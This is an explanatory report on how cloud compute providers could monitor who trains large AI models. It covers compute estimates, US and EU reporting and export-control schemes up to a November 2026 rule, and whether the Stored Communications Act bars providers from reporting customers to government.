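# Privacy law and the monitoring of who trains powerful AI models

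## Why ask cloud companies who is training large models?

Compute is the computing power that trains or runs an AI model. The largest models need so much of it that several of their developers rent it from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. A company that rents out compute (a compute provider) knows who its customers are and how much each one uses, so it is well placed to identify those training large models. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American providers to identify their foreign customers and report certain large training jobs. But privacy statutes, contracts, the US Constitution and foreign data laws all restrict what customer information a provider may inspect, keep and pass on to a government. Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about how much monitoring those restrictions rule out.

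### How much compute a large model takes

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer trains the model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. A training run is the whole computation that produces a model from data, whether it happens in one go or in stages. Its size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second.

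A common yardstick is 10^26 FLOP, the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a training run. What does that look like to a cloud company? A widely used Nvidia chip, the H100, can perform at most about 2×10^15 low-precision operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the work of a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware. In a real training run a chip does much less useful work than that, because developers often need slower, more precise arithmetic and because chips wait for data and for each other. Suppose each one manages 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. Then:

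10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours ÷ 25,000 chips = about 2,800 hours, or 116 days

Using twice as many chips would halve the time and leave the chip-hours unchanged. At $2 per chip-hour, which is within the range Epoch AI assumes Anthropic paid in 2024, the total cost is roughly $140 million.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on the role cloud companies could play in AI regulation, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimate that the same run would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, nearly twice as many chip-hours. Both estimates are of the same order of magnitude, which fits what outsiders know of actual practice. Leaked figures cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000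 older chips, each about a third as fast. Developers have since gone well past 10^26 operations. The largest run for which Epoch AI lists an estimate, xAI's Grok 4, used about five times that many.

### What the provider can see

A developer that owns its compute buys the chips, houses them, and pays for power and cooling. A developer that rents usually does so through infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider supplies raw processing, storage and networks, and the customer runs its own software on them. The provider charges for the number of chips the customer has and how long it has them, so it needs to know both, but it doesn't need to know what the software does.

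A big training run is hard to hide from the company that bills for it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, write that a provider can estimate total FLOP from chip-hours without looking at any code or data. They add that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, since chips are scarce and the customer wants thousands of them wired together in one place. They expect most customers to be either far below any sensible compute threshold or well above it.

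Customers seem to agree that providers learn a good deal. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are both its suppliers and its competitors, may "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Billing data is less informative about the very largest renters, though. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. At the speed assumed above, that many chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 58 hours. Anthropic's providers could therefore tell a government that it had enough compute for a great many runs of that size, but they couldn't tell from the invoice alone whether or when it carried one out. Developers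 also use much of their compute for other things. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and training on one side and serving users on the other. Billing data is most useful for spotting a newcomer, such as an unknown company that rents 25,000 chips for four months.

### What a government might ask for

Proposals for monitoring often combine four tasks that the law may treat quite differently. A provider identifies a customer when it collects a name, an address and, for a company, the people who own and run it. It verifies the identity when it checks those details against documents or public registers. Identifying a customer can fall well short of verifying who it is, since a shell company may give an accurate name and address that reveal nothing about who controls it. The provider logs use when it records details such as which chips the customer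 had and for how many hours. It reports when it sends some of this information to a government.

A provider can identify, verify and log without telling anyone outside the company, so Heim and colleagues treat reporting separately. They write that in many cases a provider should keep its records and hand them over only under existing legal powers such as a warrant, though a regulator might want providers to have a standing duty to report large training runs. The distinction matters in privacy law because a rule that lets a company keep a record does not necessarily let the company share it.

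The type of information also matters. Identity and payment records include names, billing addresses, bank details and the internet addresses from which people log in. Heim and colleagues found from published privacy policies and conversations with the companies that providers already collect all of these. However, a customer can fake many of them.

Usage figures are harder to fake. They cover the type and number of chips, the hours of use and more detailed measurements such as power draw and network traffic. A customer can hardly alter the hours on its bill. A provider might infer what kind of work is under way from the detailed measurements, but a customer can disguise those patterns, probably with some loss of performance.

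Contents are the code, training data and model weights that a customer stores and runs on the provider's machines. Cloud companies do not normally look at them, and sell their services partly on that promise. Contents are also a developer's most valuable assets. Finding out what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, requires either access to the contents or a technical way to prove it without that access.

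The main US statute on the subject, the Stored Communications Act, applies stricter rules to contents than to records about a customer. Most monitoring proposals involve only records, but the distinction is not perfectly clean. Heim and colleagues concede that detailed measurements of how a chip is working could reveal something about the data on it.

### The case for going through the provider

In May 2023, Microsoft called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI development, which would require suppliers to establish and check who their customers are, as banks already must. Egan and Heim developed this suggestion into a detailed scheme later that year, and much of the later debate goes back to their paper and its longer successor by Heim and colleagues.

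Egan and Heim started from a gap in US export controls. US law barred the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet, and US providers did not have to check who it was. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals because they thought it would push customers towards other suppliers. They instead proposed a compute threshold above which a provider would identify the customer and its ultimate owners, keep records, and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. For regulators, renting has a clear advantage over selling because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while an exported chip cannot be recalled.

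Heim and colleagues widened the argument from China to AI safety in general. Governments learn about the most advanced models largely from what developers choose to tell them, and developers have growing reasons to slant what they disclose. Cloud providers give governments a second source of information. There are also few providers, and each serves several developers. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, although Meta buys chips mainly for itself.

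A customer could get around such a scheme by splitting a run among several providers or accounts, so that each part stays below the threshold. Egan and Heim thought this unattractive because developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections between the chips. That is probably still true of a single run, but less so of a developer's work as a whole. Anthropic, according to its prospectus, has built software that distributes its workloads across different clouds and types of chip, so no supplier can see all of them. Providers could pool their figures, but they are competitors, and Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may be an obstacle. Compute is also an imperfect proxy for danger. Some specialised models that raise concerns about chemical or biological weapons took little compute to train, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given level of ability.

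Egan and Heim write that their approach needs no privacy trade-offs, since the provider already has the usage figures. That conclusion seems hasty, because a company that keeps a figure for billing has not agreed, or obtained permission, to send it to a government. Heim and colleagues are more careful. They accept that reporting duties carry a risk of government overreach, but argue that the risk is tolerable because the customers in question are a handful of large companies, while laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mainly protect individuals. This is a better argument, and it works well for chip-hours. It is weaker for identity records, because the checks that Egan and Heim suggest would collect the home addresses, birth dates and nationalities of a customer's owners and key staff, who are individuals even when the customer is a large company.

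### Developers that own their chips

The main limit of this approach is that a rule about cloud customers does not cover a developer that trains a model in its own data centre.

How much this matters depends on who owns the chips. Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, are as follows.

| Developer | Compute in use (median) | 90% range | Main source |
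|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Parent company |

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use. By the median estimates, they account for a little under half of the total, so a duty that applied only to outside customers would have missed more than half of the compute at these five developers. The ranges are wide, and the categories are not strict. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that Meta, for example, signed large rental deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave from late 2025.

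Some companies both rent out computing capacity and train large models themselves. In May 2026, SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site. It was also renting part of that site, along with capacity at an older one, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Willison (2026) quotes these figures from SpaceX's prospectus. A rule requiring cloud companies to keep records on their customers would cover Anthropic but not SpaceX's own training.

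Anthropic is moving towards an arrangement between renting and owning. Forlini reports that under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners will find the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them for $125.2 billion over five years. It remains a tenant, and Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) contrasts the $482 million it spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with the $321.4 billion of leases it had signed but not yet begun. But a landlord with a single tenant on a five-year lease has little reason to count chip-hours, and whether it is a "compute provider" would depend on how a rule defines the term.

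Heim and colleagues want any scheme to cover in-house compute, so that a technology company cannot avoid it by calling its use internal. Egan and Heim hoped to build on an existing presidential order about cloud customers, but thought that covering in-house compute would probably need new legal authority. Without that authority, a government that wants to know what such a company is training has to ask the company itself.

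## What have governments asked providers to report?

American plans to identify cloud customers began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers to steal data and spy, then moving to new ones before investigators caught up. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules for companies that rent out servers. Some of the hackers went through foreign resellers, companies that take capacity from an American provider and rent it to others. The resulting proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), points out that resellers might not track who their customers are, in which case a subpoena or warrant turns up very little.

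Under the order, American IaaS providers would have to verify the identity of foreigners who open or hold accounts, and keep records about them. The Commerce Secretary could also restrict or ban accounts for particular foreigners, or for a whole country, after finding a pattern of abuse. The order rested mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president regulate foreign transactions in a declared emergency.

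Reporting proposals began to cover AI with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Section 4.2(c) required the Commerce Department to propose a reporting duty, a standing obligation to send the government information without a separate demand for each customer. A provider would report whenever a foreign person did business with it to train a large model that could help with hacking. At a minimum, the report would identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed. American providers would also have to refuse to supply any foreign reseller that did not submit the same reports about its own customers.

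Neither order required providers to report on American customers, so even if both had worked as intended, the government would have learned nothing from them about a model that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on rented chips.

### The 2024 proposal: identifying customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, combined the two orders in one draft regulation in January 2024. The draft covered any US person offering IaaS, including American resellers, but not the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Its definition of IaaS included free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks.

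Every provider would set up a customer identification program to collect each customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses and telephone numbers, and the IP addresses from which the customer used or managed the account. Americans would have to supply these details too, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone. The provider would verify only foreigners, which would require it to form a "reasonable belief" about who they really were. If the customer was a company, the provider would do the same for each individual who had substantial control of it or owned at least 25% of it.

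Providers could choose how to verify customers' identities, with or without documents, to suit the risks of their business. BIS left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome. A provider's program would have to set out what the provider would do if verification failed, such as refusing to open the account, monitoring it more closely or closing it. The provider would keep verification records for two years after the customer last used the account or closed it.

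Most of this information would stay with the provider. Each year it would send BIS a certification describing the program itself: how it verified customers, what tools it used to detect hacking and large training runs, how many customers it had, and which foreign resellers it dealt with. For each foreign customer it had failed to verify, the provider would also have to give the date it opened the account, its plans for verifying the customer or closing the account, and any other information it had on the nature of the account. This part of the form came close to reporting on individual customers.

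Providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers had identification programs of the same standard, and give BIS a copy of a reseller's program within ten days of a request. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed a failing program would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

### The 2024 proposal: reporting training runs

The AI provisions went further by requiring providers to send the government details of named customers. A provider would have 15 days to report once it had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a qualifying model.

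Under the draft, a company that rents out 50,000 chips without asking what they are for might count as knowing that its customer is training a model. BIS used a definition of knowledge much like the one in its export regulations, which covers awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Officials could infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. The penalties also applied to a provider that failed to report a transaction it "should know" about.

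The draft's provisions on knowledge and detection do not require providers to open customers' files. But providers would have had to report annually on their tools for detecting training runs, and BIS could have assessed a provider's compliance or asked for an audit if it thought foreigners were likely to train large models on the provider's machines. This would have put pressure on providers to monitor more than they need to for billing, though it is hard to say how much more. For a very large order, they would probably have needed only the invoice and the sales team's notes.

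The Bureau of Industry and Security listed the identifying details that a report would contain, and they match what the identification program collects: name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. The draft regulation also asked for information about the run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and end dates
- training practices, including the main type of AI chip
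- cybersecurity practices, such as how the customer protects the model's weights

The provider could take the number of operations and the type of chip from its billing data, but it would have to get the expected end date from the contract or the customer. It couldn't see most of the customer's security practices for itself, so the report would largely repeat the customer's description of them.

The draft covered models with capabilities that could aid or automate malicious cyber activity, from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation. This test was awkward because a provider cannot judge what a model can do before it is trained, and afterwards would need access to the model to find out. BIS therefore proposed that a model would count if it met technical conditions, which might include an amount of compute. The Commerce Secretary would publish these conditions and update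 them as the technology changed.

Order 14110 had set an interim test until those conditions existed. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 50,000 H100s at the peak speed given earlier. In practice, the capability test would therefore have been a compute test, which a provider can apply from its own records.

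Violations could bring civil or criminal penalties under IEEPA, with criminal penalties more likely for deliberate breaches. Providers that ran an approved program to deter abuse could apply for an exemption from the identification rules, but not from the training reports. BIS would count voluntary cooperation with law enforcement in their favour.

### What commenters wanted changed

Commerce had first asked for comments in September 2021, when only the order on hackers existed, and received 21. Most respondents expected substantial costs. They reported that there was no standard set of customer data, though most providers asked customers for an email address and a means of payment. Many respondents wanted to vary their checks according to risk, and BIS largely allowed this. It also accepted the argument that the definition of an American provider should exclude foreign subsidiaries.

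Some commenters doubted that the rules would work, because capable hackers know how to get past identity checks. This objection is weaker for AI training, because someone training a very large model has to keep the same cluster for months, while a hacker needs a few servers for a few days and can abandon them. Others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers if the U.S. government could cut off their accounts. This objection is probably stronger for AI training, since a customer that large has more to lose if its account is closed and more reason to look elsewhere.

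The Commerce Department had asked about the EU's GDPR and California's consumer privacy law. Some respondents wanted any rule to be consistent with both, while others hoped it would help the police obtain data that had become harder to get since the GDPR. Commerce replied that it had tried to keep the proposal within national and international obligations, because the information was either not protected by law or covered by an exemption. It did not say which reason applied to which data. Its summary of the comments does not mention the Stored Communications Act, which some lawyers now regard as the main obstacle to the training reports.

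### After the revocation of Order 14110

BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump returned to office and revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind both the training reports and the detailed duties concerning foreign resellers. Trump left his own Order 13984 in place, so the rules on identifying foreign customers still had a basis.

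Trump or a later president could restore the training reports with a new order under IEEPA. The 2024 draft has never been binding, but much of the legal argument still concerns it because it remains the most detailed attempt to make American cloud companies report their customers' training runs.

### Export controls before November 2026

Export controls gave BIS another way to learn about cloud customers. BIS issues them under a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to make rules without first asking for public comment.

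According to the law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that export controls did not apply to computing capacity supplied through the cloud, and reaffirmed it in 2014. That opinion was the legal basis for the rental gap that Egan and Heim wanted to close.

Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules on the chips themselves. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), such as China, even if the company receiving them is elsewhere. A Chinese firm's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not freely buy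 the chips, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian data centre.

A January 2026 rule added customer checks to chip licensing. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, in the Federal Register (2026), allows BIS to consider applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Before the rule, BIS would normally have refused them. The exporter must certify that the buyer will use rigorous KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The application must describe those procedures and state that the receiving facility will limit the computing services it sells to others, including for AI training.

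The exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent is in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. A government therefore receives the names of cloud customers under this rule, but it gets them from the company selling the chips, which will usually have to get them from the buyer. The duty arises when someone applies for a licence, whether or not any of the users plans to train a model. Nobody has to apply, and BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year.

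### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of the rental gap on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect on publication and the public can comment afterwards. Its origins are unusual. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a recent executive order has agencies use in place of "artificial intelligence".)

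The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to re-export or transfer them abroad, if the party doing so has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS decides each application case by case. If a data centre already has the chips and later takes on such a customer, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, also needs a licence. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue.

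In *Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026)*, a law firm's guide to the rule, the threshold is an aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP) of 12 million. TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic:

2,000 × 8 = 16,000 TPP per chip

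12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At the realistic speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore applies to customers far smaller than those covered by the 2024 proposal. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together data centres linked to share resources and balance work, so operators cannot stay under the threshold merely by spreading a customer's computing across several such sites.

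Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s, which come to 16 million TPP, to a local company. The operator has to find out who ultimately owns that company. If the parent is Chinese, the operator needs a licence for a rental of this size, and BIS learns about the customer from the application. If the parent is Japanese, the company's ownership doesn't trigger a licence requirement, so BIS learns nothing about the customer, no matter what the customer is training.

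The rule requires businesses to identify their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS already has a general five-year retention period for export records, which would probably cover checks made to support a licensed transaction.

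BIS also requires reports on some shipments of chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. They do not need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter, re-exporter or transferor reports to BIS. An American cloud company could use this exception for a data centre in Singapore, but it would still need to check whether its own customers had Chinese parent companies.

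None of these provisions creates a general duty to report training runs. A data centre mainly needs to know who owns its customer and how much compute the customer gets. It can learn both without looking at the customer's software. The exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see, depends instead on what the customer does with the chips, so a data centre relying on it needs at least a credible assurance about the work.

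The rule also seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States. Its stated target is compute in foreign data centres, and it requires a licence only when chips cross a border, or are transferred or put to a different use abroad. The 2024 proposal, which applied to American providers and their products, focused on those rentals. The two schemes would have complemented each other, but only the one for foreign data centres is in force.

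### California's rules for computing clusters

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have set rules for computing providers that applied to all customers, American or foreign. Most of it concerned developers, but one part covered anyone operating a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second, the same threshold as in Order 14110.

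The operator's duties would begin when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The operator would have to record the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details and contact information, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have to repeat these checks each time a customer returned. It would also have to log the IP addresses the customer used to access the cluster, with dates and times, and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

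The bill did not require operators to report customers to the state routinely. Operators would have had to keep records of their actions for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request. This is close to what Heim and colleagues prefer in most cases. It would not have alerted the state to a large training run that nobody already suspected.

### Asking the developer instead

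Governments can ask developers to report on themselves, which avoids the question of what a provider may disclose about its customer. Order 14110 did this alongside its provider scheme. BIS followed with a second proposal in September 2024, based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

American companies would have had to tell BIS every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned to start within six months. BIS could then have asked about the company's security measures, who held the model's weights, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. A cloud provider cannot answer most of these questions. Companies would also have had to report very large computing clusters that they owned or planned to acquire, so cloud providers would have had to report on their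 own equipment, but not on their customers. This proposal also rested on the executive order that Trump revoked.

The European Union has such a duty in force. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once its general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk", or once it knows that the model will. The law presumes that a model meets the test if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The Act calls the developer the "provider", a word that the cloud debate uses for companies that rent out chips. A company that only rents out chips does not have to notify the Commission.

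Self-reporting also covers developers that own their data centres. But the government has to trust developers to come forward and count honestly, and a provider's records would be a useful check on that. For the best-known developers, whose invoices reveal little about individual runs, their own reports are likely to be more informative.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who reports or keeps records | About whom | Trigger | Status |
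|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 BIS proposal, customer identification | US IaaS providers and their foreign resellers | All customers; verification for foreign ones only | Opening or holding an account | Proposed only; Order 13984 survived the 2025 revocation |
| 2024 BIS proposal, training reports | US IaaS providers, also passing on resellers' reports | Foreign customers | Knowledge of a transaction that could result in training a qualifying model | Proposed only; Order 14110 revoked January 2025 |
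| January 2026 chip licensing rule | Chip exporter, using information from the buyer | Remote users with ties to eight countries | Application to export certain chips to China or Macau | In force |
| November 2026 rule, data centre licences | Exporter, or data centre operator after a change of use | Customers with headquarters or a parent in a D:5 country or Macau | More than 12 million TPP | In force since 19 November 2026 |
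| November 2026 rule, five-country exception | Exporter, re-exporter or transferor | Recipients of chips with US headquarters or a US parent | Shipment to one of five countries without a licence | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Cluster operator, on the attorney general's request | Any customer | Enough compute to train a covered model | Vetoed September 2024 |
| September 2024 BIS proposal | Developer or cluster owner | Itself | Run above 10^26 operations, or a very large cluster | Proposed only; Order 14110 revoked January 2025 |
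| EU AI Act | Developer | Itself | Systemic-risk test, presumed met above 10^25 FLOP | In force |

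## Does the Stored Communications Act forbid these reports?

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) probably forbids the training reports that BIS proposed in 2024, at least where the provider is an ordinary cloud company. The SCA bars a company that offers computing to the public from giving a government agency information about a customer, unless the agency has legal process (a subpoena, court order or warrant for the particular case) or an exception applies. The company may still collect and keep that information, so the SCA does not restrict most of a know-your-customer scheme. The argument is less certain for a provider that rents a whole data centre to a single customer, and no court seems to have ruled on either situation.

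### Why Congress passed it

The SCA is one part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986. Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado recall in Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) that people then dialled up a server and downloaded their messages to a computer at home. The SCA covers information that a provider already has in storage, including its customer records. The other two parts of ECPA cover information that the authorities collect as it travels. The Wiretap Act covers the substance of calls and messages, and the pen register rules cover details such as the numbers dialled.

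Information held by an outside company had little constitutional protection. If you give papers to your accountant, the government can subpoena them from the accountant without breaching the Fourth or Fifth Amendment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, *Searching and Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigations* (2002). A business that rented space on someone else's computer risked having its data obtained the same way. Congress wanted to protect such customers while giving the government a way to obtain their data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*.

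Congress expected the law to last ten or perhaps twenty years before it needed updating. It has since amended the SCA many times but has never changed the definition that matters most here. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* still defines a remote computing service (RCS) as one that offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system.

The SCA also covers electronic communication services, which let people send and receive messages. Courts have struggled to tell the two apart, and Hinz (2012), in *A Distinctionless Distinction*, argues that the distinction does not work. But the rule on giving customer records to a government is the same for both.

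### Two bans, one much wider than the other

Section 2702 of the SCA, in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, treats contents and records differently.

A remote computing service may not disclose the contents of a customer's communications to anyone. ECPA defines an electronic communication to include almost any transfer of data, which covers training data that a developer uploads to a rented cluster. The ban also extends to material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent, which covers the weights of a model trained on that data. The ban applies only if the provider holds the material solely to store or process it for the customer and has no authority to look at it to provide other services. Cloud companies that promise not to look at their customers' files should easily meet this condition.

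The ban on disclosing records is narrower. A provider may not give "a record or other information pertaining to" a customer to a governmental entity, but it may give the same record to anyone else. The SCA would let a cloud company sell a list of its biggest AI customers to a market research firm, but not send that list to the Commerce Department. This makes more sense as a way to control how governments obtain information than as a way to keep it private. Congress moved the ban to section 2702 in 2001, but notes in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* show that the earlier wording also let providers give records to anyone except a government.

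Section 2703 then sets out what a government needs in order to compel disclosure. Leaving aside the exceptions, the two sections together work like this:

| Information | May the provider give it to a private company? | May it give it to a US agency without legal process? | What can compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents, such as code, training data and weights | No | No | A warrant; on the face of the statute, sometimes a subpoena or court order with notice to the customer |
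| Basic records: name, address, means of payment, network addresses, session times, types of service | Yes | No | A subpoena |
| Other records, such as the customer's security practices or the planned end date of a run | Yes | No | A court order or a warrant |

Section 2703 allows a government to require customer records "only when" it has one of the listed kinds of legal process, the customer's consent or, in telemarketing fraud cases, a formal written request. A subpoena is easy to get, but a court order requires the government to offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. Congress adopted that test in 1994 to prevent "fishing expeditions", according to the House report on the change, which the Justice Department manual quotes.

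Court orders and subpoenas are poorly suited to routine reporting. Training a large model is not a crime, so a court could not order disclosure merely because a customer had passed 10^26 operations. The government could use a subpoena in more cases, but it would first have to suspect that there was a customer worth asking about, whereas a standing duty to report is meant to cover customers it has not thought to ask about.

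### Collecting is not disclosing

The SCA restricts only reporting, so it doesn't stop a provider from identifying its customers, verifying who they are or logging their chip-hours, none of which reveals anything to a government. The SCA also requires some retention. At a government's request, a provider must preserve its existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the request is renewed, while officials seek legal process.

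The duties can overlap. A provider that verifies a customer through a private checking company may share the customer's details with that company. If the provider instead sent the name to a government database, it would arguably be disclosing a customer record. The yearly certification in the 2024 proposal raises much the same issue where it would require details of foreign customers whom the provider had failed to verify.

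The SCA also does not restrict a developer from reporting its own training runs. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act does not apply when the government seeks records from a party to the communication. BIS's September 2024 plan to question developers directly therefore did not raise an SCA problem, and its request that cloud companies report the clusters they own would not raise one either.

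### The case against the 2024 proposal

In April 2024, three months after BIS published its draft, two experienced government lawyers pointed out the conflict. Richard Salgado had been a computer crime prosecutor and then spent 13 years as Google's director of law enforcement and information security. Robert Litt had been the top lawyer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, made an argument with four steps:

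1. A company that rents out compute is a remote computing service. The BIS draft covered services that provide "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", which closely matches the SCA's "computer storage or processing services".
2. The proposed report consists of information about that company's customers.
3. The SCA has no exception for a routine report of this kind.
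4. Neither a regulation nor an executive order can override a statute, and IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind the proposal, does not displace the SCA.

If all four are right, BIS would have been ordering providers to break the law. Salgado and Litt acknowledged that the Commerce Department might have an explanation, but they objected that the draft did not mention the problem.

The claim that the report consists of customer information is hard to dispute. Names, addresses, payment details and network addresses are all on the SCA's list of records that a government can subpoena, and the phrase "other information pertaining to" a customer is broad enough to cover the rest. The SCA may not protect information about a reseller's customers, though. The Justice Department takes the view in its manual that ECPA does not protect information about a person who is neither a customer nor a subscriber.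 When a foreign firm rents chips through a reseller, the American provider's customer is the reseller. The government could argue that details about the foreign firm are therefore not the provider's customer records, although the reseller could reply that a list of its customers is also information about the reseller.

The claim about exceptions is also strong, largely because Congress has revisited them so often. According to the amendment notes in PolicyRisk's *Voluntary Disclosure of Customer Communications or Records*, Congress changed them in 2001, 2002, 2003, 2006, 2008 and 2018. After the attacks of September 2001, it let providers disclose records in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. It later added an exception for reports about child exploitation, which go to a national clearing house. Congress has therefore made exceptions for both emergencies and routine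 reports, but never for a national emergency that a president declares under IEEPA. The existing exception for customer consent might allow the reports, but BIS did not claim to rely on it.

A court could still plausibly disagree with Salgado and Litt on two points: whether every compute provider is a remote computing service, and whether the Stored Communications Act overrides IEEPA.

### Service "to the public"

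A company is a remote computing service only if it serves the public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent machines to almost anyone with a credit card, so their ordinary cloud businesses clearly qualify. But a customer who wants 25,000 chips negotiates a long contract with the provider, which may build the cluster for that customer alone.

The best-known case on the phrase is *Andersen Consulting LLP v. UOP* (1998), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. UOP had hired Andersen to integrate computer systems and let Andersen's staff use its internal email. After a dispute between the companies, UOP gave Andersen's emails to the *Wall Street Journal*. Andersen sued under the SCA and lost. The judge held that "public" means the community at large, and that Andersen was a hired contractor with much the same access as an employee.

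The judge's reasoning partly helps and partly hurts a company that rents out chips to a handful of AI developers. UOP was not in the business of providing communication services, whereas such a company is in the business of providing computing. But the judge also thought it important that Andersen was not just any member of the community, and the same is true of a developer with a contract worth billions.

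A later manual from the U.S. Department of Justice suggests a reason for the limit that favours the government. Providers that serve the public are unlikely to have close relationships with their customers, so they may have less incentive to protect their customers' privacy. A developer that accounts for a large share of its provider's revenue has little need for that protection from Congress, because the provider already has an incentive to protect the developer's privacy.

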